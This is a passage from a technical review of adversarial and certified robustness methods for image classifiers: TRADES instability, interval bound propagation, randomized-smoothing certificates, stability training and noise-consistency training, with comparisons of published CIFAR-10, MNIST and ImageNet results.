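At β = 3 and batch size 128, a learning rate of 0.01 gave no unstable runs, while 0.05 gave ten. Training was also more stable with fewer classes. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256, one run in six was unstable at β = 1 and none were at β = 3 or 6. Lowering the learning rate on a schedule, as most people do, did not prevent instability at β = 1 on CIFAR-100, where all three runs were unstable and averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

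To catch the fault during training, Li and colleagues track the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). It uses the gradient at x′, the point where the attack stopped, to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the ball. A value near zero means that the attack has converged. In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply within an epoch while PGD accuracy barely changed. At the same time, the network's training accuracy on attacked images approached its accuracy on clean ones and in some epochs exceeded it, as though the attack were making the images easier to classify.

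Li and colleagues attribute the fault to the second term, where the search pushes the clean and perturbed predictions apart and the weight update pulls them together. No label anchors the perturbed prediction, so the network can overfit to the particular perturbations that the search produces. In batches where the gradient became erratic, its KL part spiked while its cross-entropy part stayed steady. This fits the explanation, though most of the analysis follows a single faulty run. The analysis also conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Dong and colleagues that TRADES has the steadier gradients. They looked mainly at the start of training, when the clean term dominates, and used β = 6, while the run that Li and colleagues examined broke down at epoch 102 with β = 3.

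Some runs recovered without intervention after an unusually large weight update, so Li and colleagues trigger such updates deliberately. Whenever FOSC passes a threshold at the end of an epoch, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next one. The noise makes the clean predictions worse, which causes a large update that moves the network out of the bumpy region, and training then continues normally. They also don't save any network whose FOSC is above the threshold. With the same seeds, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, the level of the healthy runs, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 points to 4.5.

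Li and colleagues conclude that nobody should fully trust plain TRADES as a multi-class baseline without their fix. That seems too strong at β = 6, since at most one run in ten went wrong even on CIFAR-100, and evaluating with AutoAttack exposes a faulty run anyway. The finding matters more for small β. The 2019 sweep goes down to β = 0.1 with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, all of which raise the risk of a faulty run. It also measures robustness only with PGD, so its upper rows could overstate robustness by more than its lower ones. Even at β = 6, the MNIST network that Zhang and colleagues released shows a mild form of the symptom, with 95.60% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD but 92.58% under Square.

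### Why the trained network has no certificate

Theorem 3.1 gives an upper bound on robust error, but this does not make TRADES a certified defence. The bound requires the true maximum over the ball, and PGD provides only the largest value it finds, which may be far too small. Even with exact maxima, the theorem would bound only the average error over the data distribution and would not identify which individual images are safe. Training also searches only around training images, so it establishes nothing about the ball around a new one.

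A network trained with TRADES may well be smoother than anyone can prove. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that TRADES limits how fast a network's output changes near the data. Turning this smoothness into a guarantee requires replacing the search for a bad x′, which checks only some candidates, with a calculation that bounds the output for all of them.

Interval bound propagation is the simplest calculation of this kind, and according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) it is at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. It starts with an interval of half-width ε around each input value. A linear layer with weights W and offset b turns the vector of centres μ into Wμ + b and the vector of half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing activation function such as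 ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, it gives a lower bound on the true class's logit minus each other class's logit, as *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out. If all these bounds are positive, no perturbation in the L∞ ball can change the answer. Unlike a smoothing certificate, this proof has no error probability.

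The intervals are valid but often much too wide. Suppose two inputs can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Each result can vary by 0.2. If the next layer adds the two results, interval arithmetic gives a variation of 0.4. But the second input cancels out, leaving twice the first input, which can vary by only 0.2. The bound is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both intermediate values depend on the same inputs, and the excess can build up from layer to layer. Cullen and colleagues note that convex relaxation, which encloses the outputs in a better-fitting shape, usually gives tighter bounds but applies less generally, and that until recently both approaches worked for only a few types of network.

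For this reason, applying the calculation to a finished TRADES network usually proves little. The bounds have to be part of the training loss so that the network learns weights that keep them narrow. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) describes the common method as combining two losses, one on the normal logits and one on the worst logits that the outer bound permits. Like TRADES, this method has an accuracy term and a robustness term, but its robustness term is normally computed against the label and can overestimate the worst-case loss.

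One certified method does adopt the TRADES form. The GloRo networks of *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* work with a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input, measured in the L2 norm. From it they compute the highest value that any competing class could reach within ε, and they append this value as the logit of an extra class that stands for "not provably robust". If the extra class does not win, the prediction comes with a certificate. The TRADES variant of the training loss is

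cross-entropy(F(x), y) + λ · KL(F̄(x)||F(x)),

where F̄(x) is the prediction with the extra class included and λ here is simply a weight. The KL term penalises the network when taking the worst case into account would alter its prediction. TRADES underestimates the worst case because its attack may miss it, whereas this term overestimates it because the limit on the rate of change is cautious. In their experiments the KL version gave higher certified accuracy than the simpler loss they had started from, although using cross-entropy in both terms often worked as well.

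Randomized smoothing is another way to certify robustness. In the repository, Zhang and colleagues list a combination of TRADES and smoothing that certifies 62.6% of images at an L∞ radius of 2/255, with 78.7% clean accuracy. An earlier smoothing method by Salman and colleagues certified 60.8% with 82.1% clean accuracy, and the best bound-based method on the list certified 54.0% with 72.0% clean accuracy. These figures are not comparable with the 53% that TRADES reaches under AutoAttack, where the radius is four times as large. The guarantee comes entirely from the vote over noisy copies of an image, and the TRADES term only shapes the network that classifies those copies.

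## How stability training penalises disagreement between clean and noisy inputs

Stability training adds Gaussian noise to the clean image, whereas TRADES takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbed copy it trains on. Stability training therefore takes little more compute than ordinary training, but the resulting network has almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Stability training became a robustness method only when researchers combined it with randomized smoothing, and they disagree about whether it then improves on plain Gaussian augmentation.

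### A remedy for compression and cropping

*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method to deal with distortions from compressing, resizing and cropping web images, rather than adversarial attacks. People barely notice these distortions, but they can change a network's output considerably. In one example, two neighbouring video frames that look identical received scores of 27% and 63% for "fox", so a system with a threshold of 50% would detect the fox in only one of them.

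Their loss has two parts:

task loss on x + γ · D(F(x), F(x + δ)), with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

The distance D depends on the task. For image search, D is the L2 distance between the vectors the network outputs for the two images. For classification, Zheng and colleagues name the KL divergence, but their formula is the cross-entropy −Σ F_c(x) log F_c(x + δ). Later papers have used both versions under the same name.

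Zheng and colleagues used Gaussian noise as a general substitute for distortions such as cropping and compression, because training against one kind of distortion did not make networks robust to others. They computed the task loss only on clean images, because training on noisy images had made the network underfit. On an image-ranking test, measured as correctly ranked triplets minus incorrectly ranked ones, the original network scored 7,312. Augmentation with noise of σ = 0.1 lowered this to 6,300, and σ = 0.2 lowered it to 5,065. A network with stability training scored 7,368.

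To save computation, they first trained the network normally, then used the stability loss only to fine-tune its last layers, with weights γ between 0.001 and 1. On ImageNet, this left accuracy on the original images almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed ones from 61.1% to 67.9%.

In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared stability training with data augmentation for several kinds of distortion, using a ResNet-18 and 200 ImageNet classes. They also tried a symmetric version, the average of KL(p||q) and KL(q||p), for distortions such as rotation, where neither copy is clearly the undistorted one. With Gaussian noise, stability training did better than full augmentation except near σ = 0.05, the noise level at which they had selected the best augmented network.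 Stability training also gave similar results over a wide range of settings, while poorly chosen settings could ruin an augmented network.

Zheng's and Laermann's findings both favour stability training for a network that has to handle clean images and unknown distortions. A smoothed classifier only has to handle one known noise level, which training can match. Augmentation did best in that situation in the comparison by Laermann and colleagues. The underfitting that Zheng and colleagues measured on images without added noise also matters less for a smoothed classifier, which never uses the network's predictions on such images.

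### Why agreement under random noise does not stop an attacker

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the stability-trained network had 94.64% clean accuracy, almost ten points more than TRADES at β = 6, but only 0.15% robust accuracy.

A linear classifier shows how a network can be stable under noise and still fail like this. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and decides by the sign of the sum, with all the weights the same size. Gaussian noise pushes some terms up and others down, so most of the changes cancel. At σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the total change is 0.1 times the L2 length of the weight vector. An attacker who moves every number by 8/255 can choose the directions so that none of the changes cancel, which shifts the sum by 1.74 times that length, or more than 17 standard deviations of the noise. A classifier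 can therefore give the same answer on every noisy copy drawn in practice and still change its answer under attack.

Real networks can do worse than the linear case because they may have small regions near a clean image where their predictions are wrong. Random noise almost never lands in such a region, so the stability loss hardly penalises it, but a gradient search can find it. Smoothing deals with these regions because the few noisy copies that land in one are outvoted. But the guarantee extends only to the certified radius, which at σ = 0.1 is far smaller than the L2 length of 1.74 that this attacker uses.

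### Li and colleagues' certificate

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept adding noise at inference, which produces a smoothed classifier. They proved a robustness certificate for this classifier before Cohen and colleagues found the exact radius. Their paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2019, and they are a different team from the one that found the faulty TRADES runs.

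The proof uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions P and Q are. For an order α > 1,

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The argument compares how much an attacker can change the distribution of votes with how much that distribution must change before a different class wins.

1. Adding noise to x and to x′ gives two Gaussian distributions with the same σ. Their Rényi divergence is α‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²), so it grows with the square of the distance.
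2. Passing both through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence. The two vote distributions are therefore at most this far apart.
3. Let p₁ and p₂ be the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up at x. The nearest distribution with a different winner makes these two classes tie and rescales all the others by a common factor. Its divergence from the original is −log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M), where M = ((p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)) is a generalised mean of the two shares.
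4. As long as the limit in the second step is below the amount in the third, the top class cannot change.

Solving for the distance gives a safe radius L, with

L² = the largest value over α > 1 of −(2σ²/α) · log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M).

Like the radius of Cohen and colleagues, L grows with σ and with the lead of the top class. It is smaller because the second step allows for every vote distribution within a certain divergence, including some that no shift of a Gaussian could produce. When the runner-up receives all the remaining votes and σ = 0.5, the two formulas compare as follows:

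| p_A | Radius from the Rényi certificate | Radius from Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.29 | 1.55 |

The older certificate's radius is thus a little under a fifth smaller in these cases, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later bound is tighter. Their bound greatly improved on PixelDP, a certificate derived from differential privacy, and was more than twice as large when the top two classes were far apart. It also extends to the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all entries. With Laplace noise of scale b, the L1 radius is −b · log(1 − p₁ + p₂), which is tight for two classes.

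### Stability training as part of a certified defence

The certificate rewards a classifier whose top class wins by a wide margin under noise. To widen the margin, Li and colleagues trained the network with the stability loss

−log F_y(x) + γ · CE(F(x), F(x + δ)),

where CE is the cross-entropy from the formula of Zheng and colleagues. They call the combination of this training and noise at test time "stability training with noise". They explicitly do not claim that the training makes a network robust by itself, and they checked what happens without the noise. When they set σ to zero at test time, the classifier became vulnerable again.

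On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 65.6% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, with 80.5% clean accuracy. The best earlier method, by Wong and colleagues, trains against a calculated bound on the worst case. At the same radius, it certified 53.0% with 61.2% clean accuracy using a single network, and 58.7% with 68.8% clean accuracy using a chain of several. Li and colleagues used 95% confidence intervals for the vote shares and multiplied the accuracies by 0.95 to allow for the error, so their certified accuracies are not directly comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues.

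Li and colleagues also attacked their classifier directly, averaging the gradient over many noise draws so that the randomness would not hide the right direction for the attack. The classifier did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against large ones, mainly in the L2 norm.

It is less clear how much the stability term contributed. Li and colleagues report a significant improvement in certified accuracy and later write that stability training generally works better than Gaussian augmentation. Their evidence is a plot in which the baseline is labelled only "without stability training". If that network was trained only on clean images, it was a very weak baseline, since networks trained without noise do badly under smoothing whatever their loss. They also do not state the value of γ, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

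### The KL version and half a million unlabelled images

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, obtained a very similar loss from TRADES. They kept the KL term and its weight of 6, and replaced the worst perturbation in a small ball with an average over much larger random noise:

−log F_y(x) + γ · E[KL(F(x)||F(x + δ))], with δ ~ N(0, σ²I).

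They mainly wanted to know whether unlabelled images could improve robustness. They reasoned that robustness mostly requires predictions to be stable around natural images, and that stability can be learned without labels. Their method, robust self-training, works as follows on CIFAR-10.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images. It reached 96.0% accuracy on the test set.
2. Collect 500,000 further images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was taken. A separate network picks the 50,000 images that look most like each of the ten classes, after the removal of near-duplicates of test images.
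3. Label the new images with the ordinary classifier. Some of these "pseudo-labels" are wrong.
4. Train a new network with the robust loss on batches that contain equal numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled images.

Carmon and colleagues did this once with TRADES and once with stability training at σ = 0.25, using a wide residual network (WideResNet-28-10) in both cases. Each stability training step took less than a fifth of the computing time of a TRADES step, so they could run four times as many steps. They then certified the smoothed classifier using Cohen and colleagues' procedure, but with 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000.

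| Stability training on | Certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.435 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled images | 58.6% | 77.9% |
| The same and 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 63.8% | 80.7% |

The radius of 0.435 is large enough to cover an L∞ attack of 2/255. Extra data therefore improved both measures, which is unusual because a gain in one normally lowers the other. Most of the benefit came from the images, not their labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images and compared self-training with training on the true labels. Accuracy was less than one point lower with the pseudo-labels.

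The stability term needs no label, so it can be applied to the new images without pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues tried this approach, which is common in semi-supervised learning. It beat training without extra data, but by much less than self-training did, which uses the stability term together with pseudo-labels. They suggest that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to train on directly, whereas a network in the middle of robust training is too inaccurate to provide its own targets.

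The table compares amounts of data and holds the loss fixed, so it provides no evidence for stability training itself. For that, Carmon and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on the labelled images alone, again at σ = 0.25. They started from the 110-layer network of Cohen and colleagues and changed one thing at a time:

- A better training recipe, mainly a smoother learning-rate schedule, raised certified accuracy by two to three points at most radii.
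- Replacing Gaussian augmentation with stability training lowered clean accuracy by about three points and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 13.
- Moving to the wide residual network added roughly two more points.

On the wide network, Gaussian augmentation remained better at radii below 0.25, and stability training was better at larger radii. Carmon and colleagues note that changing the weight should shift the balance between small and large radii, but they tested only a weight of 6.

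### Support from L1 certificates

The comparison favouring stability training that covers the widest range of noise levels concerns a different norm, L1. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which noise distributions suit which kinds of perturbation. For L1 perturbations, uniform noise worked best in their experiments. It adds an independent random number between −b and b to each colour value, and gives a certified L1 radius of 2b(p_A − 1/2).

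They considered four ways to train the base classifier.

- Augmentation with noise and ordinary cross-entropy.
- Cross-entropy on the average prediction over several noisy copies, −log E[F_y(x + δ)].
- The same loss on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, a method due to Salman and colleagues.
- Stability training with the KL term.

Yang and colleagues write that stability training with γ = 6, a value they took from Carmon and colleagues, "tended to produce the best results". They publish no table of all four, so readers cannot check how often it did best or by how much. When they retrained their best networks with it, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 70% at an L1 radius of 0.5 but rose from 18% to 28% at a radius of 4.0. On ImageNet, it rose from 55% to 60% at the smaller radius and from 25% to 39% at the larger. As in Carmon and colleagues' experiment, the gains were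 largest at large radii.

### A contrary result

Jeong and Shin, who introduced noise-consistency training in 2020, tested stability training as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit over Gaussian augmentation. The average certified radius was 0.421 with stability training and 0.424 with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, 0.521 and 0.525 at σ = 0.5, and 0.526 and 0.542 at σ = 1.0.

| Comparison on CIFAR-10 | Noise | Change from noise augmentation to stability training |
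|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Clean accuracy −3 points; certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 +13 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Uniform, best noise level for each radius | Certified accuracy at L1 radius 0.5 unchanged; at L1 radius 4.0 +10 points |
| Jeong and Shin | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | ACR −0.003 |
| Jeong and Shin | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ACR −0.004 |
| Jeong and Shin | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | ACR −0.016 |

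The two smallest differences are probably due to chance. When Carmon and colleagues repeated their training runs, certified accuracy varied by about half a percentage point in either direction. A shift of that size at every radius up to 0.8 would change the ACR by 0.004. The deficit at σ = 1.0 is harder to attribute to chance, though it too is only 3%.

Differences in the data cannot explain the conflict, because all the comparisons in the table use only the labelled CIFAR-10 images. The results also conflict after allowing for the difference in metric. The ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, so a method that loses accuracy at small radii and gains it at large ones could end up with the same ACR, but Carmon and colleagues' result suggests a net gain. If the difference between the two methods changes linearly from −3 points at radius zero to +13 points at radius 0.5, stability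 training adds about 0.025 to the ACR over that range and would add more at larger radii. Jeong and Shin measured a change of −0.003 at the same σ.

Yang and colleagues' result differs from Jeong and Shin's in both the metric and the type of noise. Their certificate grows linearly with p_A, so raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.03σ to the L1 radius. With Gaussian noise, the same increase adds 0.76σ to the L2 radius, so near-unanimous votes matter much more. Yang and colleagues also pick the best noise level separately for each radius, whereas Jeong and Shin compare the methods at a fixed σ. Only the first procedure would favour a loss that makes training under very heavy noise easier. The L1 result is therefore weak evidence about L2 certificates. It is still evidence against the idea that stability training fails under heavy noise, which the growing deficit in Jeong and Shin's figures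 might suggest. Stability training helped most at an L1 radius of 4.0, which uniform noise can certify only if its standard deviation is at least 2.3, more than twice the largest σ in Jeong and Shin's comparison.

That leaves the weight, the form of the loss and the training recipe. Carmon and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used a weight of 6, while Zheng and colleagues never went above 1. If a larger weight lowers accuracy at small radii and raises it at large ones, as Carmon and colleagues expect, a comparison at one weight tests only one point on that trade-off. The recipe alone added two to three points in Carmon and colleagues' experiments, and a new loss may need different settings from the baseline to do well.

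The choice between KL and cross-entropy could matter more than it appears to. Suppose the network can give the right class a probability of at most 0.6 on noisy copies of a difficult image. With the KL term and a weight of 6, the clean prediction that minimises the loss is only about 0.66, because a more confident one would disagree too much with the noisy copies. With the cross-entropy term, the loss keeps falling as the clean prediction approaches 1, because this term also penalises uncertainty in the clean prediction. Once the clean prediction is close to 1 for the right class, CE(F(x), F(x + δ)) is almost the same as −log F_y(x + δ), which is the loss of Gaussian augmentation. The cross-entropy version would then amount to Gaussian augmentation plus a term on clean images, and would probably perform about as well as Gaussian augmentation or slightly worse. This matches the pattern in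 Jeong and Shin's figures, whereas the two groups that report clear gains used KL. This explanation is only a conjecture, because the published comparisons differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect. Testing it would require training both forms with the same recipe at several weights.

Until someone does this, the case for stability training over Gaussian augmentation in L2 certification rests mainly on Carmon and colleagues' experiment. It changes the loss while holding the network and the recipe fixed, but it covers only one noise level and one weight. Jeong and Shin's result covers three noise levels and shows at least that stability training does not always produce the gain.

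### The objection to using the clean input

Stability training applies its label term only to the clean image x, which is odd for a method used to train smoothed classifiers. A smoothed classifier practically never evaluates the network at x, because the noisy copies all lie far from it. Changing F(x) alone, however drastically, would not affect the smoothed classifier's prediction or certified radius.

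Applying the label loss only to clean images has two possible drawbacks. First, the network has to use part of its capacity to classify clean images, which, as inputs, are quite different from noisy ones. Second, the label supervises the noisy copies only indirectly, through the clean prediction. If the network misclassifies x, the stability term trains it to assign the wrong class to the noisy copies until the label term has corrected the clean prediction, whereas Gaussian augmentation gives every noisy copy the right label from the start.

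Some of the evidence fits this objection. In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, the smoothed classifier, which votes on noisy copies, had about three points lower clean accuracy with the loss that trains on clean images. The deficit that Jeong and Shin found also grows with σ, as one would expect if the clean image becomes less useful the further the noisy copies are from it. The gains that Yang and colleagues found under very heavy uniform noise are evidence against the objection.

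The clean image is also a reasonable reference because it is the easiest version to classify, so its prediction should usually be more accurate than that on any noisy copy. When the image is ambiguous, training the network to match the clean prediction preserves this uncertainty, while training on the label pushes it towards full confidence even on a copy in which the noise has hidden the object. A network that also works on clean images can give a quick answer in a single pass when no guarantee is needed. But the certificate does not require any of this, because the network can predict the right class consistently across noisy copies whatever it predicts for the clean image.

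## How noise-consistency training penalises disagreement among noisy copies

Noise-consistency training makes several noisy copies of each training image, trains on the label for every copy as Gaussian augmentation does, and penalises the network when its predictions on the copies differ from their average. The clean image is not used in the loss. Jeong and Shin (2020) arrived at this loss in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* by starting from the certificate. They wrote down a smoothed classifier's error at a given radius and looked for a penalty with a usable gradient that would reduce it.

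### From certified error to agreement under noise

Fix the noise level σ and a target radius ε. The smoothed classifier g succeeds on an input if it gives the right class with a certified radius R(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) of at least ε. Jeong and Shin split the failures into two groups:

1 − certified accuracy at ε = P(g(x) ≠ y) + P(g(x) = y and R(x) < ε).

The first term is the natural error of the smoothed classifier. The second, the uncertified error, covers inputs that g classifies correctly but with too small a certified radius. In the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5, certified accuracy was 66% at radius zero and 43% at radius 0.5. For ε = 0.5, the natural error is therefore 34% (counting abstentions as errors) and the uncertified error is 23%.

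The split resembles the one behind TRADES, and Jeong and Shin say consistency plays the role in randomized smoothing that TRADES plays in adversarial training. But the boundary error in TRADES counts inputs that an attacker could push across a decision boundary, while the uncertified error also counts safe inputs that the certificate fails to cover. *MACER* had already used the same split, and one NeurIPS reviewer (2020) of Jeong and Shin's paper thought this limited its novelty.

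Ordinary cross-entropy handles the natural error. The uncertified error is harder to train on because nobody can compute g exactly and a count of votes has no useful gradient. Jeong and Shin get around this in three steps.

1. Drop the condition g(x) = y. This can only add inputs to the count, and it removes the label.
2. Express the radius as a share of the votes. Since R(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the radius is below ε exactly when p_A is below Φ(ε/σ). Together with the first step, this gives P(g(x) = y and R(x) < ε) ≤ P(p_A < Φ(ε/σ)).
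3. Suppose F(x + δ) is the same for every draw of the noise δ. Then every noisy copy receives the same vote, p_A is 1, and x adds nothing to the right-hand side, whatever ε is.

At σ = 0.5, the threshold Φ(ε/σ) is 0.841 for a radius of 0.5, 0.977 for 1.0 and 0.9987 for 1.5. The bound exceeds the uncertified error by the share of inputs that g misclassifies with a small radius, which is at most the natural error. In the example above, it lies between 23% and 57%.

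### Where the proof stops

All three steps are valid proofs, but they do not prove that the resulting loss works. Jeong and Shin penalise predictions for varying because constant predictions make the bound zero. This reasoning only motivates the loss, and it assumes that predictions which vary less will also produce fewer dissenting votes.

Constant predictions are sufficient but not necessary for a zero bound. For a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.5, up to 16% of the noisy copies can be assigned to another class. Even a unanimous vote doesn't require constant probabilities, since the right class wins on every copy if its probability varies between 0.6 and 0.9.

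Taken literally, the condition also rules out every useful classifier. Gaussian noise can in principle carry x anywhere in the input space, so if F(x + δ) is constant over all of that noise, F must give the same output practically everywhere, and therefore for every image. Training can produce a network that is nearly constant over the likely noise around each image but can still give different answers around different images. The label term has to keep these answers apart, because the bound no longer contains the label and a network that calls every image a cat would have an uncertified error of zero.

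This failure occurs when the penalty is too heavy. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, the paper's supplement reports a clean accuracy of 15.2% with λ = 50, close to guessing among ten digits, yet 9.3% of the images were certified correctly at a radius of 3.5. Most of the correctly classified images had nearly the largest radius that sampling allows. Jeong and Shin consider this a desirable property in a term meant to trade accuracy for robustness.

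### The loss and one training step

The full objective for an image x with label y is

E[−log F_y(x + δ)] + λ · E[KL(F̂(x)||F(x + δ))] + η · H(F̂(x)),

where F̂(x) = E[F(x + δ)] is the average prediction over the noise and δ ~ N(0, σ²I). The first term is Gaussian augmentation. The KL term is zero only when every noisy prediction equals the average. The entropy term penalises an average that spreads its probability over many classes, because a network can otherwise make its predictions agree by making them all vague. The target radius ε does not appear, so there is no need to choose one.

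Jeong and Shin keep η at 0.5, except on ImageNet at σ = 1.0, where they use 0.1. The main setting is therefore λ, which they set between 5 and 20 when they add the penalty to Gaussian augmentation. The first term could be any other loss that reduces the natural error of the smoothed classifier.

In training, an average over m draws of noise stands in for each expectation. With m = 2, one update looks like this:

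```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    d1, d2 = two independent draws from N(0, σ²I) for each image

    p1 = F(x + d1)
    p2 = F(x + d2)
    avg = (p1 + p2) / 2

    label_loss = -(log p1[y] + log p2[y]) / 2
    kl_loss    = (KL(avg || p1) + KL(avg || p2)) / 2
    entropy    = H(avg)

    loss = mean over the batch of
           label_loss + λ * kl_loss + η * entropy
    update the weights of F with the gradient of loss
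```

With only one noisy copy (m = 1), the average prediction is that copy's own prediction. The KL term becomes KL(F(x + δ)||F(x + δ)), which is always zero and has zero gradient, so only Gaussian augmentation and the entropy term remain. Stability training can work with a single noisy copy because it compares the prediction on that copy with the prediction on the clean image.

On CIFAR-10, Jeong and Shin train for 150 epochs with batches of 256 images and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which they divide by 10 after epochs 50 and 100. They add the noise before rescaling the colour values for the network, so σ and the certified radius refer to distances in the original image.

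A small calculation shows how far the loss can depart from the votes it is meant to influence. Take two noisy copies and two classes, of which the first is correct, and compare two networks:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction on the first copy | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| Prediction on the second copy | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.49, 0.51) |
| Correct votes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Label loss | 0.308 | 0.693 |
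| KL term | 0.071 | 0.0002 |
| Entropy of the average | 0.562 | 0.693 |
| Full loss with λ = 10, η = 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.04 |

Network A wins both votes and still has the higher loss. A NeurIPS reviewer made the general point that networks with different losses can have the same share of votes, and asked Jeong and Shin to state the gap between the bound and the loss more clearly. Jeong and Shin reply to such worries in the published paper that, for a fixed x, any F that minimises the two penalty terms also minimises the share of dissenting votes. This is true because both terms reach zero only if F gives all its probability to one class on every copy. But it covers only the exact minimum, which training does not reach. The theorem behind TRADES also limits the error when the loss is somewhat above its minimum, and the noise-consistency loss has no such guarantee.

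Anyone reimplementing the method may want to check which version of the loss a given weight belongs to. In an earlier draft that still circulates, Jeong and Shin used the cross-entropy between the average and each noisy prediction, with a single weight λ. This is the published loss with η equal to λ. The draft's recommended weight of 20 therefore also applies to the entropy, which has a weight of 0.5 in the published version, and the draft's results differ from the published ones.

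### Winning the vote with modest confidence

The certified radius depends on the share of noisy copies that the network assigns to the right class, regardless of its confidence in each prediction. If the network gives the right class a probability of 0.6 on every noisy copy, p_A is 1 and the image receives the largest radius that sampling allows, about 1.9 at σ = 0.5.

SmoothAdv, the adversarial training method of Salman and colleagues, and MACER both replace the share of votes with the average probability, which does have a gradient. In this example, the average probability is 0.6, which gives a radius of only 0.13. A loss based on this radius keeps pushing the network towards full confidence even though the vote is already unanimous. Jeong and Shin argue that such methods rule out many good solutions, and that this should matter most on hard tasks, where a network can't easily be confident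 under heavy noise. Their KL term only requires the noisy predictions to agree, at any level of confidence.

The advantage is a matter of degree, because the label loss and the entropy term in Jeong and Shin's objective are both lowest at full confidence and still push the network from 0.6 towards 1. The term with the largest weight doesn't add to that pressure. The objection is also weaker against MACER, which sharpens the probabilities before averaging them. With the sharpening factor of 16 that Jeong and Shin used for MACER on MNIST, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.998 and 0.002, and the estimated radius rises from 0.13 to about 1.5.

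To see whether networks trained in these ways really behave differently, Jeong and Shin took one MNIST test image, added 10,000 draws of noise and measured the log-probability gap for each copy:

log F_y(x + δ) − max log F_c(x + δ), with the maximum over the wrong classes c.

The gap is positive when the noisy copy is classified correctly. With two classes, it is 0.41 for a prediction of (0.6, 0.4) and 4.6 for (0.99, 0.01). Noise-consistency training produced smaller gaps on average than the other methods, but its gaps were closer together. MACER's gaps were spread over values in the hundreds. Stability training did not cluster the gaps in the same way, even though its penalty looks similar.

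A narrow distribution of gaps can give a larger certified radius than a high mean gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, then p_A = Φ(μ/s) and the certified radius is σμ/s. At σ = 0.5, a network with a mean gap of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 has a radius of 1.0, while a less confident network with a mean gap of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 has a radius of 1.5.

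One reviewer objected that the gap alone doesn't determine the distance to the decision boundary, which also depends on how fast the network's output changes with the input. That is true of an ordinary network, but a smoothed classifier's certificate depends only on the share of noisy copies with a positive gap, so the histogram contains what matters for this image. As evidence, the histogram is limited because it covers a single image from an easy dataset. It illustrates the proposed mechanism but can't establish that the mechanism explains the gains on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

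### How many draws the loss needs

Each extra draw costs another pass through the network, forwards and backwards, so the number of draws largely determines the price of the method. On MNIST, Jeong and Shin compared the ACR for two, four and eight draws:

| Draws per image | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.926 | 1.657 | 1.740 |
| 4 | 0.928 | 1.666 | 1.756 |
| 8 | 0.929 | 1.667 | 1.762 |

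Using four times as many draws raised the ACR by at most 1.3%. At σ = 1.0, the gain is larger than chance would explain, since the ACR varied by only about 0.002 when Jeong and Shin repeated training with five random seeds. But it is small compared with the gain from the loss itself, which raised the ACR from 1.620 to 1.740.

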